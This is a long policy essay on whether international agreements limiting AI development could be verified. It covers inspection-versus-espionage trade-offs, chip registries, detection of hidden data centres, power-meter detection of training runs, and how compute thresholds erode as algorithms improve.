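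A government's public demands for inspections are a poor guide to what it would accept itself. Coe and Vaynman found that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, because it was confident the Soviet Union would refuse and lose the moral high ground. An American or Chinese call for "full verification" of an AI agreement could have the same purpose.

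### Distinguishability, integration and the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe use the trade-off to predict which technologies states will manage to limit, based on the two features that define the dead zone.

Distinguishability is how easily states can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it between uses. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. When military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, states need more monitoring to detect cheating.

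Cheap technologies tend to be highly integrated, meaning that they are used widely in both military and civilian settings. Inspectors of a highly integrated technology are likely to also see the other weapons kept near it and the products that contain it. High integration therefore makes each inspection more dangerous for the inspected state.

Their 24 technologies are all weapons or platforms for weapons. Five of them changed category over time, which makes 29 cases.

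| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | 2 cases, agreements in both | 16 cases, agreements in all, though in 3 the limits were imposed on defeated powers |
| Military use hard to distinguish | 6 cases, agreements in 3 | 5 cases (the "dead zone"), 1 agreement, with no verification system |

Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses, which helps to explain why states let international inspectors into their reactors. The inspectors learn about a country's nuclear industry but little about its army. Naval vessels have many uses, but military ones are easy to tell from civilian ones, so states could limit them and rely on spies to check compliance. Neither solution works in the "dead zone", where a technology has many uses and its military and civilian forms are hard to tell apart. States there need intrusive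 inspections to verify an agreement, but those inspections would reveal too much about their militaries.

This problem arose in talks on anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify. It added that inspections could reveal too much, because by then satellites served much of the armed forces and the economy.

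The evidence for the dead zone is thinner than one might expect from a study of 29 cases. Only five cases fall in the zone, and states considered limits and failed to agree in only three of them, which are cyber weapons, drones and space technology. Vaynman and Volpe record no attempt at an agreement on the fourth, motor vehicles. States did agree to limit the fifth, biological technology since 1953, although the Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking compliance.

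The boundary of the dead zone is also open to question. Vaynman and Volpe put biological technology inside it and chemical technology outside, although they give chemical technology the same scores as biological technology since 1953. In both cases, military uses are narrow, civilian uses are wide, and the two are hard to distinguish. If chemical technology belonged in the dead zone, it would be a clear exception to the rule, because the Chemical Weapons Convention has an intrusive inspection system, even with the limits that industry sought to protect its trade secrets.

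### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

AI is not among the 24 technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe's placement of it in the dead zone is a forecast. They left out technologies that improve other weapons without being weapons themselves, such as electricity. They explain that including these would have made their theory look stronger than it is, because states have rarely had much reason to limit them.

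A military AI system will probably look the same as a civilian one from outside, and any sign of its purpose will be in its code. An inspector would need access to the system's inner workings to find it. But armed forces and companies will use similar systems for many other purposes, so even a limited look at one could help a rival understand the rest.

In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe repeat the forecast but propose that leading states and companies could improve the prospects by forming an "AI cartel". The cartel would require military AI to carry recognisable marks, such as watermarks, distinct hardware or specific safety protocols. Governments would then be doing deliberately for AI what the move to silos did for missiles. But armed forces increasingly buy the same models as everyone else, and with separate military hardware they would lose some of the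 savings that make commercial models attractive.

The forecast fits a ban on military AI better than it fits a limit on training. A compute cap would apply to every large training run, so an inspector would not have to separate military runs from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the wars, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military, and used spies to check compliance. Their economies would then have had to do without lorries. A compute cap would require a much smaller sacrifice, but in both cases states make a limit easier to verify by giving up more of the civilian benefits.

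*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests that large training runs are harder to verify than missile silos but easier than biotechnology. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that the clusters of chips need power, cooling and networking and depend on a concentrated supply chain, so a rival can hope to find the building. It is harder to learn what happens inside, because the same cluster may serve a chatbot, a research project and an intelligence agency.

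To check that a training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are computing. The answers could also show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how its best laboratory organises its work. Frontier training is easier to detect than most technologies in the dead zone, but inspecting it may be just as dangerous to the state inspected. A limit on training has better prospects than a ban on military AI if states can learn enough to verify it from outside the site or can restrict what inspectors learn inside.

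### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better sensors and software do not always ease the trade-off, because states can misuse the information they collect to monitor an agreement. Small satellites and AI can provide more information or make it easier to process, and a government can use either improvement for both monitoring and spying.

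Daley takes this argument further. He imagines that the United States and China agree to give advance notice of large training runs and to let each other monitor them. He assumes that both want this warning, which would be unlikely if either expected a small lead to become permanent. Even then, he argues, the problems of verification can feed one another:

1. A state fears espionage, so it restricts what monitors can see.
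2. The restrictions leave more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter verification.
4. Stricter verification requires more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

AI strengthens the loop because it can infer secrets from routine records. Reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of breakdowns might show how reliable a country's computing is, especially when a rival combines them with satellite images, job advertisements and power consumption. The state that supplies the records must also consider what its rival's future systems might infer from stored data, so it will tend to assume the worst and disclose less.

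In the worked example, with λ at 0.1, detection rates from about 23 to 80 per cent supported a deal. If better analysis doubled the amount that inspections revealed for each gain in detection, only rates from about 25 to 45 per cent would support one, leaving negotiators much less choice about its terms.

The same example shows that AI can also make verification easier. The effect depends on how much a state reveals for each gain in detection. If better analysis improved detection and espionage equally, the range would stay the same. If it helped the watching state learn enough from satellites and public records to raise detection without inspections from 10 to 22 per cent, the two states would not need inspections. Daley identifies a real danger, but nobody has yet made the measurements needed to tell whether AI makes verification harder on balance.

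### Three inspections or seven

Daley's third step depends on politics more than technology, and he illustrates it with the talks on banning nuclear tests. By early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had both accepted the idea of inspections on their own soil. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some suspicious sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

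Each number reflected a government's judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not a scientific calculation. The two sides never closed the gap, and they also disagreed over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could detect without inspectors, but it did not ban underground tests.

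Opponents of a complete ban also used a real technical problem, which was that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. How well this would work depended on the rock, the size of the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents made the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any chance of evasion as reason enough to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult evasion would be and what a state would risk if caught. Daley draws on the work of Nancy Gallagher, a historian of nuclear verification, to conclude that instruments can narrow the range of reasonable answers but cannot determine what counts as "adequate".

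A compute threshold would provoke the same arguments. Governments would have to agree on how large a secret training run the system must detect, how reliably and how soon. Some objections would expose serious faults, while others would be technical arguments made by people who already opposed the agreement for other reasons. Daley expects the advantage to go to whoever can present every imaginable way of evading the system as proof that nothing can be verified.

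Parts of the sceptics' case are open to this criticism. Dodge and Hochberg's claim that inspectors cannot check computing time or model weights would settle the matter only if an agreement needed perfect checks. Coe and Vaynman's model shows that it does not, at least where cheating takes time to pay off. In their example with slow arming, a detection rate of 22 per cent per period was enough. But supporters of an agreement cannot simply choose the lower standard, because a state could reasonably insist on near-certain detection if a single undetected run could give its rival a decisive advantage.

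States can also dispute which kinds of monitoring are legitimate. *Technology and politics*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, attributes much political friction to intelligence technology developing faster than the international rules for it. An AI agreement would need to settle which kinds of observation each side would tolerate. Otherwise, one government might consider an activity ordinary verification while the other treated it as espionage.

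### Revealing compliance and nothing else

The INF sensor suggests that states could address the trade-off by designing monitoring to reveal whether a state is complying and as little else as possible. In the model, this raises τ without raising M. Cryptographers have developed a strict version of this idea, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ideally, a data centre could prove that a training run stayed below the threshold without disclosing the model, the data or the code.

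Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, make the most detailed case that states could oversee AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips for months, while protecting models, data and code from theft. They describe six largely independent approaches, which rely on features built into chips, devices attached to them, or people, and they give a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identify. If they are right, a state could have several separate reasons to believe that its rival was complying.

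Many of these technologies do not yet exist or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues expect that, until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could get around the technical approaches. Whistleblower schemes and staff interviews could start much sooner, but what they reveal is harder to control than the output of a sensor, which can be built to measure one thing. An engineer who answers questions about a training run may give away more than either government intended.

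A system that protects secrets at declared sites cannot prove that there are no undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues treat checking that a rival has no hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips as a separate task. Searching for these could require access to places that have nothing to do with AI, a kind of inspection that both superpowers rejected in the INF talks. Without such access, states would have to rely on intelligence or on records of where chips went, or accept some risk, as the superpowers did in 1987.

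Both states must also trust the equipment. The inspected state will worry that a device collects more than it should, and the inspecting state will worry that its rival has tampered with it. After the INF Treaty came into force, the Soviet Union complained that the American scanner was recording images several centimetres larger than the treaty allowed. A device for monitoring AI would be far more complicated, and it would sit beside some of the inspected state's most valuable secrets.

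A neutral inspector could in principle see everything and report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman accept that this would remove the trade-off, but only if both states believed that the inspector was impartial and that no spy could penetrate its organisation. The United Nations teams in Iraq did not meet the second condition. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a model and report only the result. This would depend on favourable developments in AI. Both governments would also have to trust the people who built the system, although they could test it and erase its memory, which they cannot do with a human inspector.

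Daley calls the goal "filterability", meaning that an inspected state should be able to check for itself what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on, without relying on an inspector's promise to ignore the rest. He cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but considers it unproven that a whole system could do the same against a hostile government. A filter also could not control what a rival learned from its own spies and satellites. Even with a perfect proof about one training run, governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept about everything the proof did not cover.

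Daley recommends that American and Chinese experts begin testing monitoring systems before their governments take fixed positions, and measure what each system detects and what it gives away. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods for detecting nuclear explosions long before governments agreed to a complete test ban. That work took two decades. Daley thinks there will be less time with AI, so he proposes short rounds of testing that each country could start separately.

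## What monitoring of chips and data centres can detect

Some sceptics of AI verification think there is nothing for an inspector to see. Koonin sums up the problem as "No IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. He argues that it can do this because enrichment plants and reactors are large, states can watch the uranium supply chain, and nuclear tests leave traces in the ground and the air.

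Koonin argues that AI development has none of these properties. The chips are ordinary commercial products, a data centre that trains a model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone can copy the finished weights in seconds. The laboratory could be a bedroom or a bunker. He thinks even biological weapons are easier to detect, because their makers may have to order suspicious DNA, test the agent on animals or people, or vaccinate their own population. *The Path of Most Resistance*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues about AGI that arms control has historically relied on visible tests, quantities or use, whereas a bystander cannot see anyone using information technology.

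These claims cover several tasks that vary widely in difficulty. Inspectors would have to find the chips and learn what they were used for. Under some agreements, inspectors would also have to confirm the results of tests on the finished model.

### Finding the chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the fast memory that AI chips need, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that states already have the technical means to track every new AI chip from the factory to a data centre, or to halt production if tracking failed. They do not expect anyone to be able to build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years.

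Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that governments could set up a registry of chip owners and locations in less than a year. Inspectors would visit declared data centres, compare a random sample of chips with the registry, and install cameras to check that no chips leave. If 5 per cent of the chips on a site's list were missing, checking 60 listed chips at random would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. None of this requires new technology, but a government would have to open its data centres and chip factories to foreign inspectors.

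Chips could also report their locations by responding to signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each response limits how far the chip can be from the server. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure version to take at least two years, because existing chips would probably not withstand tampering by a capable state. A faster option might be to fit a small secure processor beside each chip, in a tamper-proof case. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

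A registry of new chips would not include the ones that companies already own. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures for these. Manufacturers have produced about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI traced 15.7 million (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

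Investigators who know who owns a chip may still not know where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 3 million chips, only 15 per cent of the total, although it looked only for very large sites. Under an agreement, known owners would have to declare where their chips are. The million chips without a known owner are a harder problem. They make up only 5 per cent of the total but would fill a hundred clusters of 10,000 chips. A million is a rough upper limit on the number of chips someone could be hiding, because many of them may belong to ordinary companies that nobody has investigated.

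### Searching for hidden sites

Koopmanschap and Barten estimated how easily monitors could find an undeclared data centre of a given size, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment visible from outside | If nobody tries to hide it | If someone tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to conceal, but monitors could not be sure of finding it |
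| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size | Mostly detectable | Monitors could miss it |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Similar to that of a hospital or hotel | Hard to distinguish | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air conditioning | Nothing distinctive | Nothing distinctive |

The boundary at 10,000 chips is based on a single open-source study, which tested a program that recognises data centres. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are weak evidence of where detection fails, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

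Electricity records help to narrow the search. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325, but smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw that much. A heavy, steady load is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not show that a site is an AI data centre. Monitors would also need help from local electricity companies, whereas they can use satellites without anyone's permission.

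Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic about searching for data centres. They think it may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they think an agreement should rely mainly on tracking the chips themselves. One reason is that developers are getting better at training a single model across several data centres.

Whether a missed site of 10,000 chips would matter depends on the limit placed on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that capacity. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would take about three days to perform 10²⁴ calculations, a month to perform 10²⁵, and eight years to perform 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten found proposals to prohibit training above each of these amounts. Satellites could provide much of the verification for the highest limit. The lowest comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature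 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which also proposes monitoring clusters as small as 16 H100s. Verifying clusters of that size would depend almost entirely on records of where the chips went.

People who work on AI projects may reveal activity that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including the workers who built and maintained the data centres. A whistleblower scheme could give such people regular private contact with inspectors and pay them for reports that proved correct. The scheme would need little new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work, especially in a country that punishes dissent. The number of potential informants may also fall as AI takes over more of the work.

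National intelligence agencies would be another source of information. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. Koonin, who uses the nuclear system as a comparison for AI, concedes that Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded the IAEA for a time.

### Knowing what declared chips are doing

The easiest thing to verify about a chip is that it is switched off. In the scheme that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient, every AI chip sits in a monitored building. If inspectors cannot tell what some of the chips are doing, the operator switches them off and the inspectors check that they stay off. At declared sites, a complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a limit. Verification is difficult mostly because governments would want the same chips to keep serving hospitals and businesses.

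For chips that stay on, inspectors can use compute accounting. The operator declares every job the chips have run, inspectors verify as many as they can, and both sides assess whether the unverified remainder would be enough for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, the other 360,000 would allow about 5 × 10²³ calculations. At that rate, the site could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ calculations in two months, but would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁵. Ten such sites together could reach 10²⁵ in two months, so a small unverified share at each site can matter when a country has many.

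To verify a declared training run, inspectors could repeat parts of it. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches to see whether they got the same results. Inspectors would need the developer's code and data, so they would have to do the rerun on a cluster that both governments had secured. Scher and Thiergart think such a cluster would be hard to create. Researchers still need reliable ways to recognise results that look right but did not come from a real run.

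Limiting the network connections between chips could rule out large training runs while revealing much less, because inspectors would need to see the hardware but not the code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions send out little more than text. An operator could therefore divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. At the rate assumed above, one group of 128 H100s would need more than seven months to perform 10²⁴ calculations and about six years to perform 10²⁵, so this method also works better with a higher limit.

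Chips could also record their own work. Some AI chips already offer confidential computing, a security feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on private data without either seeing the other's data. With stronger versions of this feature, a chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. Baker and colleagues think this could become the most precise method, but they doubt that present chips are secure enough. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in related security technology from Intel and its competitor AMD. Engineers often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

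*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, adds that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A government would have to trust that its rival had hidden nothing inside. Harack and colleagues expect new chip features to take several years to spread through the world's data centres.

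They have more hope for separate devices, such as sensors and network equipment, which could be simple enough for both governments to examine. With a focused effort, engineers might design, build and install these in as little as several months. Baker and colleagues suggest this would be harder, because the most revealing network monitors would require manufacturers to redesign equipment around the chips. A precise system might also need millions of devices, one for every chip. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less precise.

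### Detecting training with a power meter

The simplest of these devices is a power meter on the cable that supplies a building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether a state could use one to detect secret training at a site whose operator claims to do only inference, which means running finished models for users.

The method relies on a regular pattern in chips' power use during training. The chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and power use drops by roughly 30 per cent in each pause. Chips doing inference handle a constantly changing mix of requests, so their power use has no such pattern.

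The beat drifts when chips overheat or slow down, so a test that looks for a single frequency soon loses it. Kimpson and colleagues used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches. They divided each five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measured how strongly the power varied at each frequency. A program then looked for the strongest continuous line through all the pieces, with a penalty each time the line jumped to another frequency. A high score for the line means a beat is present, even if it has drifted.

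In simulations, the program detected at least 96 per cent of training runs and raised false alarms on 1 per cent of inference recordings. A single-frequency test caught 98 per cent of runs with a steady beat but only 23 per cent when the beat drifted moderately. A simple meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33 per cent.

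A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is too high for continuous use. A day contains 288 five-minute periods, so an honest site would set off about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive periods and set a much stricter threshold, at which about one honest site in a thousand would set off an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days at honest sites, there were three false alarms.

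They then assumed that the operator knew exactly how the detector worked and wanted to hide a training run. They tried eight strategies at 46 settings, and at 43 of those settings the detector still caught at least 95 per cent of five-minute recordings. The most effective strategy they found, a variation on one of the eight, hid 73 per cent of recordings. The combined test caught 44 per cent of the runs using that strategy within an hour, 75 per cent within six hours and 87 per cent within a day. Nearly all the runs still undetected after a day would have stayed undetected however long the meter ran.

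In an experiment with a very small language model, this strategy also took 93 per cent more computing to reach the same quality, or 81 per cent more after careful tuning. The extra computing might deter a company, but it might not deter a government. Scher and Thiergart think verification should aim to make a prohibited run take more than a hundred times as long, because states could spend billions of dollars on getting around it. For a state willing to spend that much, the 87 per cent chance of being caught is a more useful deterrent than the extra computing.

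All these detection rates come from simulated data, because companies keep their sites' power measurements secret. The simulation of training follows published figures, but Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of inference and have not checked it against real sites. Some other machines use power in a similar rhythm and could set off the alarm. Training that the agreement allowed could also set it off, since the detector does not measure the size of a run. An alarm would therefore justify an inspection but would not prove a violation.

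Measurements on real chips support the basic idea, although they required closer access. Kimpson and colleagues cite one study in which a fast probe on a chip's power cables distinguished training from inference and from work unrelated to AI with 97 per cent accuracy. In another, readings from the chip's own sensors identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent for the hardest cases when operators disguised them. Koonin's comparison with weather forecasting is fair for someone looking at a building from outside, but much weaker for an inspector who can attach a sensor to the equipment.

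### Confirming that a model test is genuine

An agreement could regulate what models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. For example, before releasing a new model widely, developers might have to test whether it would help someone build a biological weapon. Each government would then want proof that its rival had tested the real model. It could not get that proof by trying the public version, since a developer may use other models internally.

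Harack and colleagues describe a procedure that would protect the secrets of both sides:

1. The developer's computers produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the model and its code. The string reveals nothing about them, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them.
2. The developer sends the model in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that both governments have built, inspected and secured.
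3. The other government sends its test there, also in encrypted form, so that the developer cannot prepare the model for it.
4. The neutral data centre checks that the model matches the commitment, runs the test and releases only the result.

Engineers could produce the commitment with existing confidential computing or with new network equipment. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used confidential computing to run safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but these were willing partners. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect such a test from a powerful and hostile state. Harack and colleagues leave a realistic plan for the neutral data centre to future research.

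Even a perfectly secure procedure would prove only that a particular model got a particular result. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even a genuine test could miss a dangerous ability. The procedure also could not show that the developer had no other model, so inspectors would still need to account for the chips.

### How ready the methods are

The three broadest studies conclude that states could verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI development, but none found a complete system ready to use.

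| Study | What works now | What needs development | Access assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues | Verifying joint projects, and transfers of chips or knowledge if the sender accepts some risk of misuse | Verifying rules on data-centre computing, which is impossible today but feasible after five years of serious effort | Inspection and continuous monitoring of hardware in all relevant data centres, plus a neutral data centre |
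| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblower schemes, staff interviews and intelligence work, all of uncertain reliability | Chip features and attached devices, with no date given | Contact with staff, and chips or devices that both sides have vetted |
| Scher and Thiergart | Inspections, cameras and a chip registry | Secure location reports from chips, in at least two years, and secure processors beside chips, in two to three | Inspectors inside data centres and chip factories |

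Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as three separate ways of verifying an entire agreement. Harack and colleagues, however, think evidence from staff is too unreliable for an agreement to depend on, although it could support other methods. This disagreement matters most in the next few years, when the technical methods will be least ready.

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access can often rely on what already exists instead of advanced technology. But they assume worldwide political will like that of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Their study is a good answer to Koonin's claim that inspectors would have nothing to inspect, but it does not resolve Koonin's doubt about whether governments would let them in.

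The agreement among these studies is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because the field is small. Miles Brundage and Aaron Scher are each an author of two of the three, and Mauricio Baker also worked on the power-meter study. All of these studies rely more on argument than on experiments against a determined opponent.

The five-year estimate by Harack and colleagues starts only once governments make a serious effort. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in 2024 grants for research on secure devices like those Scher and Thiergart propose fitting beside chips. After announcements in 2025, they expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work. These sums would buy at most a few hundred H100 chips.

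### What remains of Koonin's claim

Koonin is right about small training runs. A hundred chips leave no distinctive trace outside the building, and adapting an existing model can take far fewer calculations than training a new one. But his own example, a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), is too large to train at home. By a common rule of thumb, training one on 15 trillion fragments of text takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which would take 1,000 H100 chips six months.

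A site of that size would be hard to find from outside. But if the developer rented the chips, as Koonin imagines, the cloud company would have records of the job. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten surveyed would require cloud companies to check who their customers are.

He is also right about copied weights. Once someone has taken a copy out of a data centre, no record of chips or electricity will show where it went. States could only try to prevent copying, with strict security and limits on how much data can leave the building. Early detection is therefore essential. Daley argues that a system that discovers a prohibited run after someone has copied the model provides information but no warning. Frontier training usually takes months, so a method that detected a run within a day would leave time to respond, if the training took place at a site the monitors knew about.

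The largest gap in monitoring is the use of finished models. Serving millions of people takes many chips, but a dangerous use may need only a few. Baker and colleagues think that security features on chips and the strongest network monitors might detect this, while power meters and whistleblowers probably would not. Daley adds that a finished model can gain new abilities without further training when it has more computing time to reason about a problem.

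This gap is a problem for Koonin's own proposal. He prefers bans on a few uses of AI, including weapons that kill without real human control, partly because he expects them to be easier to verify than a general limit on development. Harack and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about weapons. They expect that after five years of serious work, states could verify rules on computing in data centres but would still have only a limited ability to verify rules on AI-enabled weapons, which are mobile and secret.

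## How limits on computing power weaken over time

A limit on training compute is easiest to verify when it is high. But as developers learn to do more with each chip, the limit has to fall to keep ruling out dangerous models, and it may have to cover training runs too small for inspectors to detect.

Treaty drafters choose to limit compute because a developer can estimate how many calculations a training run will need, and inspectors can compare the estimate with the chips on site. Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. Compute has also been a fair guide to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it as one of three drivers of progress, along with algorithms and data. The training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and the biggest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ calculations.

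Compute is only an indirect measure of the abilities that governments fear. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a compute threshold works only while training dangerous models requires large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold remain harmless. He wants governments to keep the option of restraint, and thinks several trends could permanently remove it.

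### How the stand-in fails

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but estimates of the rate vary widely. A 2024 study cited in the *International AI Safety Report* estimated that the compute needed falls by a factor of two to six each year, and Barnett cites estimates from three to 60. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found annual reductions by factors of two to 400, with a median of about ten. Its data were sparse, and the paper describes its method as quite unreliable.

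Small projects may gain less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run. At about 10¹⁵ calculations, which one H100 chip can do in a few seconds, all the innovations tested together cut the computing needed by a factor of about eight. The paper's extrapolation to 10²² calculations suggests that switching to the transformer design alone would cut it by a factor of about 350. If future advances follow this pattern, limiting violators to small runs would also deny them much of the benefit of new algorithms. Proposed treaty limits are well above both sizes, so it is unclear how much this would help.

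Progress may have sped up in 2026. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, disclosed the pretraining loss of 13 models in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. This loss measures how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text after pretraining, the first stage of training, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Pachocki attributes most of the change to long-term research and investment in compute, so the figures do not show how much came from algorithms alone.

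A limit on training also excludes the computing time a finished model uses to reason about a problem. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up in several measures of progress around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Nearly all of the company's progress in those years therefore came from later stages of training and from reasoning. A treaty could count the later training towards its threshold, but not the reasoning. Barnett adds that if a dangerous result needs a lot of reasoning time, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

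Developers can also spread one training run over many sites. Under the draft agreement to halt superintelligence, a cluster of 15 H100s would escape monitoring but would need more than five years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations. A hundred such clusters working together could reach it in 19 days if the connections between them caused no delay. In practice slow connections waste computing time, but Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to reduce the waste.

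Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also hides compute. A distilled model's total leaves out the compute used to train the model it learned from, so it can stay under the threshold and still perform nearly as well as a model far above it. There is no annual rate for distillation comparable to those for algorithms, but the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese developers show that it already happens on a large scale. Distillation requires a better model to copy, so if the best models stay frozen, it can help others catch up but will probably not take them much further.

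### From months to days

Other states have time to react to a training run only while it lasts. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 289 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, and 100,000 chips need about 29 days. If efficiency triples in a year, the same number of chips can reach the same capability in a third of the time. The table uses a range of published rates.

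| Efficiency gain per year | Time for 10,000 chips, one year from now | Time for 100,000 chips, one year from now | Years until 1,000 chips could do the job in 289 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 29 days | Never |
| 2 times | 145 days | 14 days | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 96 days | 10 days | 2.1 |
| 10 times | 29 days | 3 days | 1 |
| 60 times | 5 days | Half a day | 0.6 |

Suppose an agreement has inspectors visit every 90 days, and governments need another 60 to confirm a violation, consult one another and act. In the worst case, they would respond after 150 days, soon enough to stop a 289-day run but not a 96-day one. A power meter that raised the alarm within a day would cut the response time to 61 days. That would be fast enough after one year of tripling efficiency but not after two, when the run would take only 32 days.

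At a site with 100,000 chips, even instant detection would fail today if governments took 60 days to respond. Inspectors there would need the authority to switch off the chips, or governments would have to agree on a response in advance. Sites that large are hard to hide, but small sites are more difficult cases, and efficiency gains make them fast enough to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a method of control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They expect the search for hidden chips to reach that point first. Chips that are already monitored stay monitored even as the number of chips needed to matter falls.

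### How long a pause could last

A pause could become less stable even if both countries kept to it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's work. If the leader stops alone and the follower's research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after this many months:

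T = ln(1 + u) / δ

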